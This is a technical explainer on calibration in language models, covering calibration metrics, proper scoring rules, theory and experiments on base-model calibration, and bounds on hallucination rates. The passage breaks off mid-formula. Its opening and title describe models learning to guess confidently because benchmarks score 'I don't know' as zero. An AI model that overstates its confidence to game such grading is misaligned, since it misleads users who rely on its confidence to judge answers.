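# Calibration in base language models, its loss after post-training, and grading that rewards confident guessing

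## What it means for a language model to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather service is calibrated at 70% if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a language model, which generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among them. Of all the answers to which the model attaches a confidence of 0.7, 70% should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, and add that no practical system meets it perfectly.

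Calibration matters because people who cannot check an answer have little besides the model's confidence to judge it by. Models trained only to predict text are often fairly well calibrated, while the assistants that companies build from them tend to be overconfident. Both kinds also state falsehoods. One explanation for why they keep doing so is that most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. All of these claims depend on how one defines the model's confidence, and there are several possible definitions.

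### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort.

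Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparisons without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a final number matches the answer key or a program passes its tests.

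For calibration, the important distinction among post-training methods is between SFT and the others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that pretraining and SFT both minimise log loss, a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise other objectives. The paper's theory gives no reason to expect calibration from these methods, but does not rule it out.

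### Putting a number on the mismatch

Measuring calibration requires knowing the model's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and whether the answer is right. The usual procedure is to sort answers into bins of similar confidence, say ten bins of width 0.1, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots the fraction right against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence.

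Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For example, suppose a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.9, of which 7 are right, and ten at 0.6, of which 6 are right. The gap is 0.2 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

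Ten answers per bin is far too few. A model that is right exactly 90% of the time in the long run when its confidence is 0.9 would still get 7 or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, and overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin. A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues mention, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

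The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the twenty answers above score 0.245. If the model had given the first ten answers a confidence of 0.7, the score would have been 0.225 and the ECE zero.

Calibration measures are not hard to compute, and most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong. But in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey. The lack of published figures helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from outside researchers working with open models.

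### Four places to read the confidence

Token probability is the most direct signal of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the probability of the chosen letter is used as the confidence. For an answer several tokens long, the confidence is the product of the token probabilities, often corrected for length.

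Even on multiple-choice questions, an evaluator has to choose how to measure the model's confidence in an answer. Some of the probability may go to tokens that are not answer letters, such as "The", so the evaluator can either use the letter's raw probability or divide it by the total for all valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed ECE both ways for five small open models across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the worst case, the same model on the same questions had an ECE of 0.891 by one definition and 0.066 by the other.

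Token probability understates a model's confidence in a free-form answer when the answer can be worded in several ways. The model's probability is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", though all three mean the same thing. To measure semantic confidence instead, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to the same question, group them by meaning (with the help of another language model in many of the tests), and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 0.7.

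Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model writes when a prompt asks for one, such as "80% sure". Many papers call it verbalized confidence. It is very easy to collect, and ordinary users can see it, unlike token probabilities.

The last signal is behaviour, such as hedging with "possibly" or declining to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether abstention is related to a model's internal confidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard multiple-choice factual questions, recorded its token probabilities, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. It tended to abstain when that confidence was below about 77%. In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered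 internal activations directly. Shifting them toward the "low confidence" pattern made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and shifting them the other way reduced the rate to 7.0%. Abstention therefore carries information about internal confidence, although in GPT-4o, dropping more than half the questions raised accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

These signals can disagree badly within a single model. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small tuned model, on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam on which it got 23% right. Its token probabilities were roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.085, but the confidence it stated in its replies was far too high, with an ECE of 0.625. All five of the main models in that audit were worse calibrated by stated confidence than by token probability on MMLU-Pro. On easier tests the gap was mostly small, and stated confidence was sometimes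 better calibrated. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

Which signal is better calibrated, token probabilities or stated confidence, can depend on how the token probabilities are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. This change reversed which signal had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the signal and how it was measured.

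### What a calibrated model can still get wrong

A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it is right 30% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong. Most people would still prefer a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports certainty, although that model is miscalibrated.

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right on 70% of the questions has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence can't be used to identify errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that a weather forecast that only repeats the historical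 average for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely to be of much use.

Another model with the same 70% accuracy assigns a confidence of 0.95 to half its answers and 0.45 to the other half, and is right at those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but a user who discards every answer below 0.5 keeps half the answers, and 95% of those are right.

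Researchers usually measure this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the two-level model scores about 0.80. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would make a calibrated model underconfident without changing its score.

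Good calibration alone does not let a model remove its errors without also discarding many correct answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, where AUROC measures how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from errors. To cut errors among its answers to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The AUROC values they found in earlier work on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. This is a simulation in a paper that argues for a position, and the exact losses depend on how the confidences are distributed.

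Honesty is distinct from calibration, partly because the word has two uses in this literature. Yona and colleagues use it to mean that a model's words match its internal confidence, whether or not they are true. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures this by rating each assertion in a reply from 0 to 1 for how decisively it is phrased, and again for the model's internal confidence in it. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two ratings. A model that produces the same wrong date in all 50 samples and states it without hedging gets a perfect score for what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake.

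The constant "70%" model can fail the same test. Suppose its internal confidence is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the rest. Its stated confidence differs from its internal confidence by 0.25 on every question, so it scores 0.75, even though it remains perfectly calibrated against the facts.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honest" in a broader sense, for a model whose confidence matches its ability, as measured by whether its answers are correct. That is very nearly calibration. The narrower sense seems more useful because it allows for a speaker who is sincere but wrong.

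### Scores that reward the true probability

The constant model gets a perfect ECE, so training a model to minimise ECE alone could produce exactly that model. A proper scoring rule prevents this. Its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it holds, and the rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly.

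A model minimizes its expected Brier score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose an answer is right with probability q and the model reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q.

Log loss charges −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. The slope of its expected value with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum again lies at p = q. For contrast, take a rule that looks just as sensible and simply charges the absolute difference between report and outcome. These are the expected penalties when the true probability is 0.7:

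| Reported confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If a forecast is scored by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a model gets the best expected score by claiming certainty in the more likely outcome. Training on that rule would unintentionally teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

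Proper scores also reward discrimination. The constant "70%" model has a Brier score of 0.21, while the model that splits its answers between confidences of 0.95 and 0.45 gets about 0.15, although both have the same ECE.

Minimising log loss on each token during pretraining does not guarantee that a base model will be calibrated. Log loss is a proper score, so predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected value, but training may not reach those probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that a deep image classifier trained with log loss was substantially overconfident. Late in training, its error rate on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for them got worse, as measured by log loss.

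## Why predicting text produces calibrated probabilities

Log loss favours calibration because a systematically overconfident model could lower its loss simply by reducing its confidence. Suppose that, on a large group of two-answer questions, a base model gives one answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model's average log loss on the group is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or about 0.696 with natural logarithms. If it gave those answers 60% instead, the loss would be 0.673. The reduction of 0.023 would be the same with more than two answers, as long as the probabilities of the other answers stayed in the same proportions to one another.

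The change is the same wherever the model's confidence is 70%, so making it doesn't require identifying which answers are wrong. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, should find a rule that simple if the model can represent it.

The overconfident image classifier of Guo and colleagues fits this argument. Its log loss on unseen images was rising when its developers stopped training, and an available adjustment that would have reduced the loss had not been made. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers and language models to training habits. People who train classifiers watch the error rate and often continue while the log loss on held-out data rises, whereas people who train language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises.

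### The slope of the loss

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a compact version of this argument for whole strings of text. The authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, start with a finite set of plausible strings, some valid and some erroneous, and write |E| for the number of erroneous ones. The training text follows a distribution p that contains only valid strings. The base model is another distribution, p̂, over the same set. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Their measure of miscalibration is

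δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that falls in A and the share of the training text that does. The threshold is 1/|E| because that value is needed to derive a lower bound on a base model's error rate, and δ is a term in that bound.

The definition also applies to answers to questions. For a question about someone's birthday, with answers in a fixed day-and-month format, there are 364 wrong dates, so A contains every date to which the model gives a probability above 1/364, or about 0.27%. If the model puts 70% of its total probability on the dates in A, and the answers in the training text fall among them 60% of the time, then δ = 0.1.

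To see what this has to do with the loss, multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s. The total is then no longer 1, so divide everything by Z(s) = s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A). The average log loss on the training text becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log Z(s)

The middle term appears because the rescaling multiplies the probability of a share p(A) of the training text by s, and the last term appears because it divides the probability of all the text by Z(s). The derivative with respect to s is −p(A)/s + p̂(A)/Z(s), which equals p̂(A) − p(A) at s = 1. The absolute value of this difference is δ.

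So whenever δ is not zero, the loss has a nonzero slope at s = 1, and some other value of s would give a lower loss. In the birthday example, the best value is about 0.64, which brings the model's share in A down to 60% and lowers the loss by the same 0.023 as before.

This is a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining, but it doesn't prove that any particular model has one. It assumes that the model family can approximate the rescaling and that training gets close to a local minimum. An auditor can check δ fairly easily by comparing the fraction of training strings that exceed the threshold with the fraction of the model's own strings that do, using a sample of each.

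A small δ is also a much weaker property than a small ECE. ECE compares confidence with accuracy at every confidence level, while δ uses one threshold and pools everything above it. If the model assigns 40% and 20% of its probability to two groups of strings in A that make up 20% and 40% of the training text, the errors cancel and δ is zero. δ is also zero for a model that has learned nothing about language and gives every string the same probability, because no string exceeds the threshold and A is empty. Kalai and colleagues compare δ to a minimal check on a weather forecaster, which tests whether the average forecast matches the frequency of rain over all days with a forecast above some level. The statistician Philip Dawid's stricter 1982 standard requires a match at each forecast level separately.

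### From strings to meanings

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple covers every level of confidence and applies to an answer's meaning instead of its exact wording. It uses a collapsing function, B, to assign each possible reply to a class, such as all the replies that mean "Paris". The model's probability for a class is the sum of its probabilities for the strings in that class. The largest sum is the exact semantic confidence, and the share of sampled answers that fall in that class is an estimate of it. B can also sort replies by something other than meaning, and a model may be calibrated for one choice of B but not another.

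A model's probabilities can be adjusted by multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by some factor and then renormalising. The factor can depend only on the semantic confidence, so an adjustment might lower the top class's probability wherever it is 70% and raise it wherever it is 40%. In the paper, a model is locally loss-optimal for this family of adjustments if none of them would lower its average log loss. By Theorem 7, a model is perfectly calibrated in its semantic confidence on a set of questions if and only if it is locally loss-optimal on them.

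The proof resembles the calculation for δ. The slope of the loss along any adjustment is the average, over all questions, of w × (confidence − correctness), where correctness is 1 or 0 and w is the weight that the adjustment gives to that confidence level. If this slope is zero for every choice of weights, it is zero when only questions with 70% confidence get weight, so accuracy on those questions must be 70%. The same argument applies at every other confidence level. Conversely, if the model is calibrated, all the slopes are zero, and because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the size of an adjustment, no adjustment of any size lowers the loss.

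No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the paper also bounds how much miscalibration adds to the loss. For log loss, the bound implies that a model with a calibration error of c could lower its loss by at least 2c² per question by making the best adjustment. With c = 0.1 that is 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example above. With c = 0.01 the reduction can be as little as 0.0002. Training therefore pushes strongly against large miscalibration but hardly at all against the last traces, so this mechanism should be expected to produce only approximate calibration.

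Because of the link between calibration and loss, one can also test calibration without bins by fitting a correction to a model's predictions and checking whether it lowers the log loss on fresh text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses this test on small character-level models and on publicly released language models. Any drop in the loss is a lower bound on the calibration error. Finding no drop is much weaker evidence of good calibration, because a more flexible correction might have lowered the loss.

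### What the model must predict before it writes

Theorem 7 doesn't explain why a base model would be locally loss-optimal. One difficulty is that a language model outputs only a probability for each next token, so it can't directly adjust the total probability of "Paris" answers. To make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of the opening words according to where each opening tends to lead.

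Theorem 10 gives the rule for doing this. Let f be the factor by which the adjustment multiplies the top class, and let g be the probability that the reply will end up in that class if a given token comes next. The model should multiply that token's probability by 1 + (f − 1)g and then renormalise. Suppose a model gives "Paris" answers 70% in total, and the aim is to reduce this to 60%, which requires f ≈ 0.64. With three possible openings, the first token changes like this:

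| Opening | Old probability | Chance the reply means "Paris" (g) | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| "It's" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| "Rome" | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Applying the same rule to the tokens that follow "It's" brings the total for "Paris" to exactly 60%.

The hard part is getting g, and the arithmetic after that is trivial. Under the theory, a model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the likely meaning of its own answer, both before it starts writing and at each point afterwards. It does not need to be able to identify the correct answer.

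Nakkiran and colleagues call the whole chain a conjectured mechanism, and they have proved only parts of it. They fully prove the equivalence in Theorem 7. They also claim that a model which can predict its own answers will find the adjustments easy to learn, but Theorem 10 proves only that a small circuit attached to the model could compute the adjusted probabilities, not that gradient descent would find that circuit. They assume that pretraining removes all miscalibration that is easy to remove. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues lends this assumption some support. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments would not lower the loss of the lowest-loss network in a slightly larger family. But nobody knows whether real pretraining finds anything like the lowest-loss network.

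The conjecture also covers only the top answer. Full calibration would require the probabilities of all classes to be jointly correct, including those of unlikely answers. The family of adjustments needed for this is enormous, and the authors do not expect a model to learn it.

### Tests on base models

For their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues simplified the condition. They predicted that a base model will be calibrated if, with a little extra training, it can learn to state its own distribution of answers given only the question. This should be easy when the model answers straight away but hard when it reasons step by step, because its answer is not settled until the reasoning is done.

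They ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and post-trained versions. The questions came from four datasets:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level maths
- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models

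Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions. The prompt included five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. Only the two maths datasets used the reasoning style. The researchers sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard boundaries between bins.

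Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. On the competition-level problems, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 in these two styles. The sentence style is the more demanding test of the theory because the researchers varied the wording of the example answers so that the model would spread its probability over many phrasings of the same answer. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident on the same questions.

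Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones when they answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to compare models by scale, so accuracy was used as a stand-in for scale. It showed no correlation with calibration error. This fits the theory, in which calibration only requires a model to predict its own answers, whether they are right or wrong.

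Using the same 50 samples to pick the most common answer and to measure its share tends to inflate confidence, because the answer that comes out ahead is often one that chance has overrepresented. A model that splits evenly between two answers has a true semantic confidence of 0.50, but the larger group will contain about 56% of the samples on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), which evaluates commercial models, includes a variant that avoids this bias by picking the answer with 25 samples and measuring its share in the other 25. The bias makes models look more confident than they are, so it can't explain why base models look calibrated, although it could hide a few points of underconfidence.

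### When base models reason step by step

The same base models became underconfident on both maths datasets when they reasoned before answering. For the three Qwen3 models above, the calibration error on competition-level problems rose to about 0.2.

The underconfidence arises because correct solutions agree on one answer while incorrect solutions are spread over many. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem give 72, and the other 20 give various wrong numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.6. But on GSM8K, the most common answer after step-by-step reasoning is almost always right, even when only about 60% of the solutions agree on it, so accuracy on such problems is close to 100%, far above the confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues call the winning answer a weak plurality.

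This can happen even though the model could lower its log loss by giving more probability to its leading answer. To do that, it would have to favour the first words of solutions that end in 72 over those of solutions that end in 68, before working out either one. It usually can't, because it can't produce the answer immediately, which is also why reasoning helps.

The right confidence in 72 depends on how someone uses the model. A person who reads a single solution will see 72 only 60% of the time, so a confidence of 0.6 is about right. A person who samples 50 solutions and takes the most common answer should be much more than 60% sure of it.

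The researchers also tested whether calibration is associated with a model's ability to predict its own answers. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained each model to produce its final answer immediately, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In the reasoning style, this meant skipping the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the model's actual distribution of answers. KL divergence is the extra log loss from using one distribution in place of another.

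This gave 15 cases, one for each model in each answer style. The calibration error was small where the distance was small. Both were large in the reasoning cases and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in sentences.

That agrees with the theory, but 15 cases from one model family on one dataset are thin evidence. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which also differ in other ways, such as length. The smallest model is more informative because it answered directly and was still both bad at predicting its own answers and badly calibrated, so the style of answer can't explain its poor calibration. It is also an exception to the general finding that small base models are well calibrated.

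### Earlier evidence from multiple choice

Researchers had already found good calibration in base models when the whole answer was a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model only had to choose a letter, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Under the Apple theory, this is an easy case because the first token is the whole answer.

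In these tests, calibration improved when the prompt included example questions. It also improved with model size in almost every case, unlike in the Apple experiments. The two findings about size are compatible because they concern different signals. A model that answers with a letter has to choose an option and then match it to the right letter. Small models may be bad at the second step, though neither paper tests this.

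Calibration depended heavily on question format. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 examples in the prompt did not fix this. A model can answer the ordinary questions by comparing the options, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of the others is true. Good calibration on the ordinary version is weak evidence of that ability.

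"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether a model can judge its own answers. The model first answers a question, then a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. The examples came from the same test as the questions, so these results are for a model that has already seen what the task looks like.

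P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Producing this estimate requires training beyond pretraining. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded how many were right, and trained the model with an added output to predict that fraction. One version was trained only on TriviaQA, and another was also trained on arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage from a story. Neither was trained on GSM8K. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions that the 52-billion-parameter model usually got right from the rest.

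| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the ability to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't carried over to new tasks, but the calibration often did not. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly too low on other tasks. On LAMBADA it was low for practically every question. Training on all four tasks fixed this, but it made P(IK) too high on GSM8K, where it had been too low.

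P(IK) seems to measure more than how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

### Unfamiliar questions and long texts

The log-loss argument applies only to the data a model trained on, and base models aren't pretrained on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is so large and varied that a base model behaves as though it had trained on each of their datasets. To be calibrated on several datasets at once, the model must also be able to tell them apart. Otherwise it could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on maths at the same confidence level, and no adjustment applied equally to both would reduce its loss. Their four datasets are easy to distinguish, so their experiments barely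 test this condition.

Even on familiar subjects, the loss compares the model with what people wrote, which may not be true. If most of the text on a topic repeats a misconception, a model that matches the text well will be confident and wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues mention TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a case where they would expect their results to fail. But Kadavath and colleagues had found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt showed lettered options. This doesn't refute the expectation, because choosing the true answer when it is printed next to the false one is a different task from producing it unaided. It does mean that a model isn't necessarily miscalibrated where the guarantee doesn't apply.

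Models can also become miscalibrated as they generate longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is the average log loss it would have on text it generated itself. The two should match if the model's uncertainty about its own text is realistic, but they do not match in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. As the generated text gets longer, entropy per token increases and the quality of the text declines. The match improves only very slowly as models get larger.

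A low log loss is not enough to prevent this. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a 2020 result by Braverman and colleagues that sets an upper limit on the mismatch, based on how close the model is to the true distribution. The limit grows roughly as the length of the text to the power 1.5. Total entropy can grow only in proportion to length, so for long enough texts the limit is larger than any possible mismatch.

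The usual remedy is to cut off unlikely tokens during generation, which lowers entropy but raises log loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* proves that a model could in principle lower its entropy without raising log loss if it had a way to predict the future entropy of a text from its beginning. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that, for short answers, a model can correct its confidence only if it can predict the meaning of its reply before writing it.

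## Why a calibrated base model still states falsehoods

A base model can be perfectly calibrated and still answer some questions wrong nearly every time. Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in the training text. The best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 (ignoring leap years). Each date then has a confidence of 0.27% and is right 0.27% of the time, as calibration requires. But a base model writes by sampling from its probabilities, so the date it gives will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only the date and can't tell how low the model's confidence was.

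People who write "She was born on" nearly always go on to give the date. A base model continues text the way people do, so even when it hasn't learned the date, it is likely to produce one rather than a statement that the date is unknown. The result is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated as fact.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) illustrate the conflict between predicting text and writing true text with a made-up sentence about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard works well if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like this one will produce mostly false ones, because very few combinations of person, meal, place and day ever happened.

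A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only copies sentences from an error-free training set, but both are bad at predicting new text. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the true distribution of text would make no errors either, but training it would take an impractical amount of data. Kalai and colleagues therefore prove a minimum error rate only for models that are calibrated, and only when valid statements are hard to tell from false ones.

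### Judging a statement and generating one

The proof compares generating text with a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each string valid or erroneous. Half the time the string is drawn from the training distribution p, which contains only valid strings, and otherwise it is drawn uniformly at random from the set of errors E.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. It labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise. This is the same threshold that appeared in the definition of the miscalibration δ. The bound is

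err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a string sampled from the model is an error
- err_iiv is the fraction of strings that the classifier labels wrongly
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings
- δ, as before, is the gap between the shares of the model's output and of the training text that lie above the threshold

Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small for many kinds of facts because there are far more wrong statements than right ones. When both terms are small, the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.

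The factor of two comes from errors that the classifier accepts. It accepts an error only if the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, but the string appears in the Is-It-Valid problem with probability 1/(2|E|). Each such string therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier can also reject a valid string, which it does when the model gives that string a probability of 1/|E| or less. Let b be the share of the training text made up of such strings. They add b/2 to err_iiv, because half the strings in the problem come from the training distribution. By the definition of δ, the model must put at least b − δ of its probability on strings at or below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid strings, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

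The bound is nearly tight in the unknown birthday example. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 0.9973, and the actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

The bound applies to any probability distribution over text, whether or not the system produces text one word at a time. It therefore doesn't rely on the popular explanation that a model hallucinates because it starts a sentence it can't finish truthfully.

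The bound also helps to explain why base models make some errors much more often than others. Spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn, so err_iiv can be close to zero, in which case the bound doesn't imply that the model will misspell words. Other errors occur because the model can't represent the pattern. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't use a pronoun earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of". If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

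Letter counting seems to be a similar case. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to models receiving text as tokens of several letters, which makes it hard to count letters without spelling out the word.

### Facts that appear only once

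Birthdays follow no pattern, so even a better model can't work out a date that is missing from its training data. How often this happens can't be counted directly, but a standard method estimates the share of facts that are missing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of examples in a sample that are singletons, meaning that their fact appears exactly once. If one training example is removed at random, its fact is missing from the rest only if it was a singleton. So if 20% of the examples are singletons, there is a 20% chance that the removed fact is new to the remaining data, and about the same chance that the next fact from the same source will be new to the full data. The guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) implies that,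 with 100 million independent examples, the estimate is within about 0.0006 of the true chance that the next fact is new at least 99% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text sometimes gives the answer and otherwise contains "I don't know", which always counts as valid. The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

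err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

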